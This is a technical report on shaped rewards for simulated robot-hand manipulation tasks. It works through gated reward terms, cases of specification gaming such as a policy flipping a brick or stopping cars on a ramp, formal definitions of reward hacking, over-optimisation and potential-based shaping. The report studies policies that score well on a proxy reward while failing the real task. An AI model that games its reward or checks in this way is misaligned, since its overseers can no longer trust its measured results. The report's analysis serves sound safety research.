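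In ShadowHandKettle the gated term is 0.5 − 2s, where s is the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket's handle, so the term is negative when s is more than 25 cm. Suppose the spout starts 50 cm away and the two hands approach their handles at the same rate. When the five fingertips of each hand average just over 14 cm from their handle, the gate is closed and the total reward is about −0.4. As they move closer, the gate opens and the total falls to about −0.9. It doesn't return to −0.4 until the fingertips average 9 cm from their handle.

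After that the reward rises steadily as the spout gets closer. With fingertips averaging 6 cm from the handles, the total is 0.9 − 2s, which is −0.1 at the starting distance and 0.8 at the success boundary of 5 cm. A hand could avoid the gated term by keeping its fingertips just over 14 cm away while the other hand holds on, for a total of zero. Once the spout has moved 5 cm closer, holding on with both hands gives a higher reward than this, so the gate makes learning harder but gives little incentive to fail. If the spout had started 80 cm away, the hands would have had to carry it 35 cm before holding on gave a higher reward than hanging back.

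ShadowHandPen, in which the hands pull a pen and its cap apart, has a gated term of 5p − 0.8, where p is the distance between the two parts in metres. The term is negative until p reaches 16 cm, and success requires 30 cm. The reward for bringing the fingers closer offsets this much less than in the kettle task, because it fades exponentially with distance. If the two parts start 10 cm apart (an invented figure), opening the gate reduces the reward by 0.3 per step. With fingertips averaging 5 cm from the pen, the two finger terms together add back only 0.16. The fingertips must average less than 3.8 cm from the pen before holding it closed gives more reward than staying away from it.

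The other gates vary a good deal:

| Task | Gated term | When the term is negative | Success test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door opening, both versions | 2 × gap between handles | Never | Gap of at least 0.5 m |
| Bottle cap | 30 × distance of cap from bottle | Never | At least 0.03 m |
| Door closing, both versions | 1 − 2 × gap between handles | Gap above 0.5 m | Gap of at most 0.5 m |
| Kettle | 0.5 − 2 × distance of spout from bucket handle | Distance above 0.25 m | At most 0.05 m |
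| Pen | 5 × distance between parts − 0.8 | Distance below 0.16 m | At least 0.30 m |
| Block stacking | 2 × (0.24 − summed distance of both blocks) | Sum above 0.24 m | Height error of at most 0.03 m, with both blocks near their places |
| Pot lifting | 3 × (0.385 − distance from target) | Distance above 0.385 m | At most 0.05 m |
| Scissors | 5 × (0.59 + joint angle) | Angle below −0.59 radian | Angle of at least −0.3 radian |
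| Cup swinging | w/(θ + ε) − 1 | θ above w − ε | θ of at most 0.785 radian |

In door closing, the term is negative in every state that counts as a failure and reaches zero only when the task counts as done. The bi-dexhands documentation describes closing a door inward as pushing, so the hands may be able to avoid the penalty by staying too far away for the term to apply. Closing it outward requires catching a handle. When the handles are 80 cm apart, hands close enough for the term to apply lose 0.6 per step.

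For pot lifting, the bi-dexhands documentation gives the constant as 0.985, while the listing by Lee and colleagues gives 0.385. The one-digit difference could be a typing error or a deliberate change. If the pot starts half a metre from its target, taking hold of both handles adds nearly 1.5 per step with 0.985 but subtracts 0.35 with 0.385. Moving the hands from the edge of the gate to the handles adds only 0.16, so even a perfect grip cannot offset that penalty.

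The scissors task has a better gate. If the scissors start at −0.59 radians, which is probably where the constant comes from, grasping them doesn't lower the reward, and opening them by any amount raises it immediately.

Block stacking has a second gated term, described in the previous section, which starts when both blocks are within 7 cm of their places. It equals 50 × (0.05 − height error), with the error in metres. Suppose the lower block is in place and the upper one comes straight down onto it. At 7.1 cm too high, the term is zero because its gate is closed. At 6.9 cm it is −0.95. The term climbs back to zero at 5 cm and reaches 1, the success threshold, at 3 cm. Between 7 cm and 5 cm, the term therefore penalises the hands even though they are lowering the block as the task requires.

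### When dropping the object stops the losses

The sign of the total reward matters most where an episode can end early. Ending early lowers the expected return if the remaining rewards are expected to be positive, as it does when the counter in MotrixLab's task reaches 50. If the remaining rewards are expected to be negative, ending early raises the expected return, even if the episode ends because the hands dropped the object.

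In the kettle task, the shaped reward can favor knocking the bucket down over completing the task slowly. The episode ends when the bucket's handle falls to a height of 20 cm, and the printed reward function has no drop penalty. When the fingertips average 15 cm from both handles, the reward is −0.5 per step. Suppose the policy earns that reward for m steps before reaching a success worth 0.8 per step. At γ = 0.99, completing the task is worth more than knocking the bucket down immediately only if m is below about 95. This calculation assumes the success rewards continue forever, and a fixed episode length would lower the limit.

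For cup swinging, whether failure earns more than success depends on the weight w in the configuration file. If ε = 0.1 and the fingertips average 6 cm from the handles, their distance subtracts 0.6 from the reward at each step. With w = 1 and the cup at the edge of the success tolerance, the total is −0.47, so the hands would earn more by dropping the cup and ending the episode than by holding it there. With w = 5, the total in the same position is about +4, so they would earn more by holding it.

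DoorCloseOutward, a door-closing task, avoids this problem by adding 6 to the reward at every step. The episode ends if either hand's summed fingertip distance reaches 3 m. Before that point, the total reward cannot be negative unless the handles are several metres apart, so ending the episode early would not increase the return.

### Why a conflict between two states may not matter

Training optimizes the policy for a high shaped return, H, over whole episodes, so if the shaped reward ranks two states in the wrong order, the error affects the result only if the policy has to choose between them.

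In ShadowHandOver, an exact match in position and rotation earns the highest reward and is also a success. A catch 2 cm away and half a radian off in rotation earns 0.74, more than the correctly rotated failure at 4 cm. If the hands can learn such a catch, the best policy under h succeeds, and the conflict between the two catches in the table at the start of this section doesn't affect it. The conflict matters if the hands can control position only by giving up control of rotation. Suppose they can make only two throws. A spinning throw always lands 2 cm from the target but half a turn off, and a gentle throw always lands 4 cm away with the right rotation. Training on h then favours the gentle throw, even though only the spinning throw succeeds.

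A temporary loss also matters less if a large enough gain follows. Ignoring the small finger terms, hands that hold the closed pen at −0.3 per step can earn +0.7 per step once it is 30 cm open. In a long episode with γ = 0.99, opening the pen is worth more than staying away if it takes fewer than about 120 steps. At γ = 0.96, the limit is about 29 steps. Heavier discounting can therefore make failure worth more than success even if the reward function stays the same.

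Comparing states one at a time can also miss a conflict. In the cube-turning task with a bonus of 250, a step that brings success earns far more than any step without it, so every such comparison correctly favours success. But a hand that takes 150 steps per target would earn more by waiting just short of success, because the reward for waiting adds up and the cube is no longer in a favourable position after a success.

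Even when the policy that maximizes the shaped reward succeeds at the task, training may get stuck before finding it. A penalty at a gate may train the policy not to move the hands closer before it has ever reached what comes after the gate. Better exploration can help with this problem, but not when the policy can already succeed and gets more reward by waiting.

### What to check before training

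Most of these conflicts take a few minutes to find with a calculator, and the following checks would have caught all of them:

1. Compare the least rewarding success with the most rewarding failure. Vary everything that appears in h but not in r, such as rotation, grip or effort, and include states only just inside and just outside the success boundary.
2. Add up the shaped reward over whole episodes, using the real discount factor and episode length. Compare a competent success with waiting near the goal, finishing only half of a two-part task, and dropping the object at once.
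3. Work out what happens after success. If the environment draws a new target or ends the episode, the bonus should be worth more than the rewards the hand gives up.
4. Evaluate each gated term at the moment its gate opens, with the object where it starts. If the term is negative there, change its constant so that it starts at zero, and check that it doesn't turn negative again on the way to the goal.
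5. Check the sign of every term by moving the object or the hand slightly in the right direction. This sounds too obvious to need saying, but some participants in a study by Lee and colleagues wrote rewards for moving away from the cabinet they were meant to open.
6. Check the sign of the total in ordinary states as well. If it is usually negative and a drop ends the episode, add a drop penalty large enough to outweigh the losses that the drop would avoid.
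7. Repeat the sums after changing a weight, the success tolerance, the control rate or the discount factor.

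## What happens when a policy optimises the shaped reward too far?

The calculations in the previous section show where a policy could earn more reward by failing, but not whether trained policies learn to do so. For robot manipulation, much of the evidence on this consists of individual cases that researchers happened to notice. The best known involves a Lego brick.

### The flipped brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm learned nothing, so they added rewards for the stages along the way:

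| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Gripper within a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | First brick on top of the second | 1 |

The fullest version also gave up to 0.125 for approaching the first brick, and between 0.25 and 0.5 for carrying it towards the second.

While the team was still designing these terms, the arm collected the grasping reward without grasping the brick, by turning it upside down. The reward measured the brick's height from the wrong point. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies this point as the bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down.

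*Specification gaming* makes it sound as if the reward grew with the height of the brick's bottom face. A co-author corrected this in the comments on a copy of the article on the forum LessWrong, explaining that the arm received a fixed reward once that face was more than 3 cm up. Stacking the brick upside down would have earned the same grasping reward but taken much more work.

The remedy is to measure height from a point that rises only when the arm lifts the brick. The published reward requires the brick to be 3 cm above the table, which Popov and colleagues say is possible only if the arm is holding it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a stricter description of the finished stack, in which the red brick's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting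 positions. Popov and colleagues give no figures for the faulty version, including how many training runs ended with a flipped brick.

The amounts in the table suggest that this case, usually cited as pure gaming, was also a failure of search. Suppose the faulty reward used the same amounts. An arm that flips the brick at step 30 and then does nothing collects 0.25 for each of 120 steps, or 30 in total. An arm that completes the stack at step 50 collects about 100. The best policy under the faulty reward would still have stacked the bricks. The mistake gave the arm an easy partial reward, and the arm then failed to find the larger one. The test in the first section, which scores a correct example of the task with *h*, implies that better exploration might have solved the problem without correcting the reward.

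A second failure had a similar cause. The arm held the first brick without stacking it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. With the published reward values, holding the brick right next to its place earns almost 0.5 per step. If lowering it meant ten steps with no reward, the arm would lose about 5 and would need another ten steps at 1 per step to catch up. Stacking would still earn more over a 150-step episode, but an arm that explores at random will experience the loss many times before it first experiences the gain.

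In a third case, the arm learned to grasp the brick in a way that made stacking impractical. The reaching and grasping reward terms did not depend on how the arm held the brick.

### Missing terms and wrong signs

An omission like this can be hard to tell apart from gaming, because in both cases the robot does well on the reward and badly on the task. NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Results*, part of an Isaac Lab tutorial, gives an example in which a simulated arm has to move its end to a target position and orientation. After training, the arm reaches the position but doesn't try to match the orientation. The reward contained two terms for position and small penalties for movement, but nothing for orientation. The tutorial fixes this by adding a penalty for orientation error with a weight of 0.1.

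The arm's reward didn't depend on orientation, so the arm gained nothing extra by getting it wrong, whereas the flipped brick earned a reward meant for something else. The arm's reward therefore needs a new term for orientation, while the brick's loophole requires correcting an existing term. Adding a term can also create a new conflict, since the arm now has to trade orientation against position. The main position penalty has a weight of 0.2 per metre, so on those two terms alone, one radian of orientation error carries the same penalty as half a metre of position error. The second position term increases the penalty for errors near the target.

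More recent evidence comes from the study in which Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students to write shaped rewards for opening the drawer in FrankaCabinet. The students could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise their reward, but they had little time. The researchers then trained new policies on each finished reward. On the normalised scale, where 1 is the task return of a policy trained on the benchmark's own reward, the policies trained only on the students' rewards averaged 0.44. (This average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs.)

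Two of the twelve rewards had the wrong sign on the distance term. Three others that did poorly were close to the original but weighted its terms differently. One of them gave the penalty on large actions a weight of 1 instead of 7.5.

These results show that hand-written rewards often produce poor policies. They don't show how often policies game those rewards, because Lee and colleagues report the policies' task return but not their shaped return. A low task return could come from gaming, poor exploration or opening the drawer late.

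Collections of anecdotes are even less informative about frequency. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of gaming by 2020, from boat races to simulated walking. These leave no doubt that gaming happens, but people rarely write up the hundreds of training runs in which nothing odd happened, so the total number of runs behind the examples is unknown. Such lists also favour behaviour that is easy to spot on video, and would probably omit a hand that gives up 5% of its successes to reduce an effort penalty.

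### Is there a shaped reward that is always safe to optimise?

One response to these cases is to look for a shaped reward that no policy can exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a reward exists. In this report's notation, they call *h* and *r* *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$H(\pi) > H(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) < J(\pi').$$

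Switching from π′ to π then raises the shaped return and lowers the task return. The spinning and gentle throws in the previous section are a pair like this. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*. They can still be unhackable if *h* gives two policies the same return and *r* does not.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, at 1. A reward that covers only the attic is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic, worth 1 to the owner, to cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. A reward that covers the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot has no reason to clean the kitchen, but it never strictly prefers a set of rooms that the owner considers worse.

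This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another cleans the bedroom and kitchen nine days out of ten and does nothing on the tenth. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom gives the first robot 1 per day and the second 0.9 on average, even though the second is worth more to the owner, at 1.8 per day on average compared with 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the set of available policies includes all the small variations around some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

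The proof is simplest when the robot can choose a policy at random at the start of each episode. If *h* and *r* are unhackable and neither is indifferent, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. We can rescale their returns, H and J, so that the best policy scores 1 on each and the worst scores 0. Suppose another policy scores 0.8 on H and 0.6 on J. Using the best policy in 70% of episodes and the worst in 30% scores 0.7 on both. Switching from the original policy to this mixture lowers the shaped return H but raises the success return J, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. The same argument works for any policy whose two scores differ, so every policy must have the same rescaled score on H and J, and the two rewards must rank all policies identically.

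Considering only policies with a nearly optimal shaped return, or only policies that act almost deterministically, does not help. For any finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that some unhackable proxy is neither indifferent nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one straight line. If they do, every reward rises, falls or stays level along that line, so a proxy can only rank the policies as the true reward does, rank them in reverse or rank them all equally.

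For robot hands, the negative result applies to nearly every benchmark. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, which a simulated hand doesn't have, but the mixing argument doesn't depend on that. Since the *h* and *r* in the previous section rank some behaviours differently, they are hackable, and so is almost any shaped reward an engineer would write. The definition is therefore a poor way to tell good rewards from bad ones, because it counts every conflict equally, even one between two policies that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice.

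### Why success often improves before it falls

Training on shaped rewards can work even if nearly all of them can conflict with success. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) H and J can rise together while the policy has room to improve in every direction, then diverge when it reaches a limit.

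In an invented example, a hand turns a cube to reach targets. An episode lasts 30 seconds, and reaching a target takes 2 seconds. The shaped reward gives 1 for each target reached and 1 for each second spent holding the cube steady. The success signal gives only the 1 for each target. Rewards are undiscounted.

| Stage of training | Targets reached | Seconds holding | H | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
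| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No time left over | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| End | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

At first the hand wastes most of its time, so it can learn both to reach more targets and to hold the cube for longer. If it improves at both equally quickly, it has used up the whole episode by the time it reaches 10 targets and holds the cube for 10 seconds. The reward function is still the same, but the hand has no spare time left, and each target takes 2 seconds that would earn 2 points if spent holding the cube. From then on, the hand can raise H only by giving up targets, and J falls back to zero.

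The general version replaces targets and seconds with the *occupancy measure* of a policy, a list of how much discounted time it spends taking each action in each state. The return is the sum of each of these times multiplied by its reward. A reward is therefore a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and the possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Training moves in the direction of *h* until it hits a side, then slides along it. If *h* and *r* are less than 90 degrees apart and training starts inside the region, J rises until training hits the first side. Each time training changes direction at a side, J may start to fall, and the risk grows with the angle between the two rewards.

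Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when to stop training. Suppose the designer doesn't know *r* but is confident that it lies within an angle θ of *h*. Training should stop at the first policy π_i for which

$$\frac{H(\pi_{i+1}) - H(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert h \rVert,$$

where η_i is the occupancy measure of π_i and ‖h‖ is the length of the shaped reward as a vector, after removing any part that no policy can affect. The left side is the gain in H for each unit of change in behaviour. When this gain becomes too small, some reward within the angle θ would fall if training continued. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but the formal result has it right.)

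In the cube example, *h* and *r* are 45 degrees apart and ‖h‖ is √2, so the threshold is 1. On the first stretch, H rises by about 1.41 for each unit of change. On the second, it rises by only 0.45, which is below the threshold, so training stops at 10 targets, the best point on this path. If the designer knew the angle was less than 18 degrees, the threshold would drop below 0.45 and training could safely continue, because every reward within that angle of *h* would still be rising.

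To see how common this pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids with sides of 2 to 14 squares. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. This figure can't be applied to robot hands, because the rewards were random numbers and the proxies were blends of two random rewards, whereas engineers try to make *h* agree with the task. The stopping rule prevented every such fall. However, because it is designed for the worst reward within the angle, it often stops training while the actual true return is still rising. The average loss in true return was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment.

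The rule would be difficult to use on a hand, because the angle is unknown and estimating the occupancy measure would take many episodes. It is also mostly unnecessary in simulation, where researchers can run the success test at regular intervals and keep the best policy. The geometric account is more useful for explaining why a shaped reward can work well for most of training and then stop working.

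### More capable policies

Stronger training can also expose a flaw in the reward that a weaker policy would miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine deliberately flawed rewards in four environments. They mainly varied the neural network's size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured both the flawed and the true reward.

| Environment | Flawed rewards tested | True reward fell | Sudden change in behaviour |
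|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the policy controlled a few cars joining a highway. The aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the highway moving and raised the average speed but left the passengers in those cars stuck. The change came abruptly at a certain network size, so extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted it.

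Longer training and finer control over actions could also lower the true reward. In Riverraid, when the flawed reward penalised jerky movement too lightly, the true reward first rose along with it and then fell as training continued. Larger networks did not cause a fall in this case, so it is not among the five failures in the table. In traffic control, finer control over the cars' acceleration left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true one.

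The insulin result depends on which reward is treated as the true one. Pan and colleagues trained the policy to reduce health risk but judged it by cost, from the point of view of a patient who cannot afford much insulin. The larger network lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but increased spending on insulin. Many patients would consider that an improvement. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reverses the roles in a related task, with health as the true reward and cost as the flaw in the proxy.

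Checking beforehand that the two rewards agree would not have prevented most of these failures. Pan and colleagues found that the two were positively correlated in most of their tasks, even where training lowered the true reward. The correlation was weaker in fully trained policies than in early ones, but usually still high. Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this observation. In their account, a designer pictures some ordinary behaviour, called the *base policy*, and writes a reward that correlates with the true one under that behaviour. Training then leads the policy into situations that the base policy rarely visits, where the two rewards may be almost unrelated. By their definition, hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a reward ends up with a lower true return than the base policy.

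Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is less demanding than Skalse and colleagues', as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out. Suppose a base policy succeeds in half its episodes, an intermediate policy in 80% and the final policy in 70%. Training has gone too far, but the result isn't hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the final policy still beats the base policy.

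In all five of their environments, the policy trained on the proxy earned less true reward than the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for leaving the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
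| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot trained on a model of human preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Grid world with tomatoes to water | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The penalty in the last column follows from a bound that Laidlaw and colleagues prove. Write *c* for the correlation between *h* and *r* under the base policy π_b, and σ_h and σ_r for their standard deviations. If H and J are averages per step, then

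$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_b)}{\sigma_r} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{H(\pi) - H(\pi_b)}{\sigma_h} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For each situation and action that the new policy encounters, we divide how often it occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the base policy. The average of these ratios, minus 1, is χ². With a correlation of 0.8 and an improvement in H of one standard deviation, the bound guarantees a better true return as long as χ² is below about 2.8. Above that, the true return may still improve, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

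Penalising differences in individual actions worked less well, and in the pandemic and glucose tasks it did not improve on the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin at every step changes each action only a little, but eventually takes the patient to very different glucose levels. Similarly, PPO's clipping offers little protection because many small updates can move the policy far from where it started.

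None of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, Pan and colleagues or Laidlaw and colleagues involved manipulation, and Skalse and colleagues trained no robots. The mathematical results apply to manipulation more readily than the numerical ones, but even the bound is hard to use in practice with robot hands. An untrained policy almost never succeeds, so *r* is zero nearly everywhere and has no meaningful correlation with *h*. The base policy would have to succeed at least some of the time. An early version of the trained policy or a policy that imitates human demonstrations might be good enough.

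### Reading H and success together

For a hand task, the best evidence of over-optimisation is a pair of learning curves showing shaped return and success rate for the same policies under the same conditions. They narrow down the possible explanations but are rarely enough on their own to identify the right one.

If success rises and then falls while H keeps rising, over-optimisation is the likely cause. If H falls as well, training has probably become unstable, since a policy that is exploiting H would not get worse at it. Changes in the task can produce the same pattern as over-optimisation. Some training schemes tighten the success tolerance or vary the physics more as the policy improves, so success may fall even though the policy is as good as before. To check, one can save the policy at peak success and at the end of training, then test both on the same fixed set of starting positions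 and targets. If the later policy has a higher H and a lower success rate, the two are the kind of pair that Skalse and colleagues use to define a hackable reward.

The highest success rate measured during training is partly luck, so the policy that achieved it needs a fresh test. Suppose a researcher measures success over 100 episodes at each of 50 points in training. If the true success rate is 80%, each measurement has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the highest of the 50 will usually be well above 80% even if the true rate never changes. A fall from 80% to 74% between two particular measurements is only about one standard error of the difference. With 1,000 episodes per measurement, the same fall is about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.

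When success levels off while H continues to rise, there may be nothing wrong. A hand that already succeeds 98% of the time can still raise H by moving with less effort or reaching its targets sooner. If success levels off at 40%, the first thing to check is which terms of the shaped reward are still growing. Growth in the effort term alone suggests that the policy is making a mediocre solution more efficient. If a term meant to reward progress grows without more progress, that suggests a loophole, and a video will often show what it is. Scoring a scripted success with *h* can then show whether the reward is bad or the search has stalled.

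The curves are hardest to interpret when success stays at zero. If H is also flat, the policy has probably learned nothing. If H rises and then levels off, the policy may have completed an early stage and got stuck, or found a loophole in that stage. The flipped brick would have produced this second pattern, with a steady grasping reward and no stacks.

Popov and colleagues ran an experiment that separates a search problem from a reward problem. With a reward only for the finished stack, the arm learned nothing when both bricks started on the table. They then kept the same reward but started episodes at random points along the path of a policy that could already do the task. The arm learned to stack in every training run within a million steps, less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots. The reward was therefore good enough to teach the task, and the difficulty was reaching the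 first success. If the arm had moved away from a nearly finished stack even after practising from there, the reward would have been the more likely cause.

Averaging over training runs can make all three patterns harder to see. If five runs each reach 90% success and two of them then collapse to zero, the average falls to 54%. If those two collapse at different times, the average looks like a gradual decline that didn't occur in any of the runs. Popov and colleagues shade the range between the best and worst of ten runs, which makes a collapse easier to notice.

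A success bonus in *h* also makes it harder to tell whether the other reward terms track success. In Isaac Gym's cube-turning tasks, the curves for shaped return and consecutive successes rise together partly because the shaped return includes a bonus for each success. Plotting the shaped return without the bonus would show whether the other terms also rise with success.

The curves for the other manipulation studies in this section show only one of the two quantities. Popov and colleagues plot the average return under whichever reward they used. A return above 100 meant reliable stacking, but a return of about 35 could have come from an arm that held the brick for most of the episode or, under the faulty reward, from one that had flipped it. Lee and colleagues plot the task return for every benchmark task, including the hand tasks, but not the shaped return, so a reader cannot tell whether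 H was still rising when the heuristic policy's curve went flat. Their released code already logs the task reward, so logging H too would produce paired curves for all of these tasks.

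## Does potential-based shaping close the gap?

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known early case of a progress reward going wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, since part of every circle leads towards the goal.

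Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account in seminar slides on a 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. That paper gives the standard remedy, which is to pay for progress and take the payment back if the progress is lost. The designer chooses a function Φ, the *potential*, that assigns a number to every state, usually a higher one for states closer to success. At each step from a state s to the next state s′, training adds

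$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the success signal r. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is optimal for r + F exactly when it is optimal for r alone, however badly the designer chose Φ.

### Why the added rewards cancel

Over the first three steps of an episode, the discounted sum of F is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

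Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. After T steps the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), and if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first part shrinks to zero as the episode goes on. The policy has no influence over the starting state, so with h = r + F,

$$H(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

for every policy π. The shaped return and the task return differ by a constant. They therefore rank all policies identically, including the mediocre ones, which makes the pair unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. (Training on F without r would be pointless, because every policy would then have the same return.)

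Suppose an object lies 20 cm from its goal and each action moves it 10 cm closer or 10 cm farther away. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. A naive bonus adds 1 for every move towards the goal. The potential is 1 at 20 cm, 2 at 10 cm, and 0 once the episode is over.

Moving the object closer and then back earns 1 from the naive bonus. With potential-based shaping, the move closer earns 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 and the move back earns 0.99 × 1 − 2 = −1.01, so the loop loses about 0.02 after discounting.

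| Behaviour | Success signal alone | With naive bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.99 | 2.98 | −0.01 |
| Closer, back, closer again, then to the goal | 0.97 | 3.92 | −0.03 |
| Closer and back forever | 0 | 50.25 | −1 |

With the naive bonus, the hand gets the highest total by never finishing the task. Potential-based shaping makes every total equal to the task return minus the starting state's potential, which is 1.

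The incentive to wait beside a target disappears in the same way. In the AllegroHand example, a rotation term of 1/(θ + 0.1) gave a waiting hand a reward of 5 per step. Used as a potential, the same expression adds at most about 4.6 in total while the cube turns towards the target, then subtracts 0.05 for every step the hand waits.

### In what sense the form is necessary

The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar theorem to Porteus in 1975 and credit Ng, Harada and Russell with a partial converse. If F does not have the potential form, adding it changes which policy is optimal in at least one task.

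The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose two routes lead from one state to another, and F adds a total of 3 along one and 1 along the other. F can't be potential-based, because a potential-based reward would add Φ(end) − Φ(start) along both. We can then construct a task in which the second route earns 1 more than the first under r. Adding F makes the first route better by 1, which reverses the choice.

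*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) states that the potential form is the only safe one without assumptions about the reward and the dynamics. This matters to a designer who knows nothing about the task, but one who knows the reward and the dynamics has other options. For example, doubling the reward for success adds r, which is not a potential difference, and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A hand-written reward that lacks the potential form may still be good for its own task, but someone has to check it.

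### Why the same optimum may be no easier to find

The theorem compares policies by their exact expected returns. PPO works from a limited batch of episodes and may stop far from the optimum, so in practice the usefulness of F depends on whether it improves the next update.

The cancellation of the shaping terms is a drawback here. If episodes end with a potential of zero, every failed episode from a given start has the same shaped return, −Φ(s_0), whether the cube almost reached its target or never moved. An ordinary shaped reward would give those two failures different returns. Potential-based shaping can only help through timing, because the reward for progress comes right after the action that produced it and the matching penalty comes later.

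PPO can benefit from this early in training. It usually estimates advantages from the rewards of the next few dozen steps, with quickly shrinking weight on later ones, and relies on the value function for the rest. An untrained value function does not predict that the shaping reward will later be subtracted, so the early shaping reward dominates. Once the value function is accurate, its predictions include the subtraction, and the shaping no longer affects the advantages. In effect, the potential is a first guess at the value function. Wiewiora proved this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for algorithms that learn a value for each action (a *Q-value*). A learner that receives F makes the same updates as one that receives only r but starts with the potential added to its Q-values.

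The ideal potential Φ is the true value of each state under the optimal policy, V\*. The best action in any state then earns zero on average, and every other action earns less. But even this potential can fail if the initial Q-values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko found this on a 25-by-25 grid where the program had to cross from one corner to the other. It converged quickly when the Q-values started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. With a start of 1, every action looks worse than the untried ones once the program has tried it, so the program works through all of them. With a start of −1, almost any action looks better than the untried ones once tried, so the program keeps repeating whatever it tried first.

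The size of the potential matters too. In the example above, the move that reaches the goal earns 1 for success and loses the potential of 2, for a net reward of −1. The return over the whole episode is correct, but a learner whose value estimates start at zero receives a penalty at the moment of success. Under these conditions, Müller and Kudenko derive that the potential should stay between 0 and 1. Dividing the example's potential by 4 would make the final reward +0.5.

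Small steps create another difficulty. With a positive potential, progress of δ earns a negative reward whenever

$$\delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s).$$

One possible potential for a cube that still has to turn through an angle θ is Φ = 1 − θ/π. At 36 degrees from the target, Φ is 0.8, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the cube has to turn about 1.5 degrees closer in one step before the shaping reward becomes positive. At 60 actions a second, that is roughly a quarter of a turn per second, and a slower approach gets a negative reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest a potential that grows exponentially as the cube nears the target. With their base of 32, the minimum turn falls to about half a degree per step and is the same at every distance.

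PPO should suffer less from these wrong signs, because it compares an action's return with the value function's prediction rather than with zero, and standing still earns an even lower reward than slow progress. Müller and Kudenko tested only Q-learning and its neural-network version, on grids and two classic control problems, so their experiments don't show how large the effect is for robot hands.

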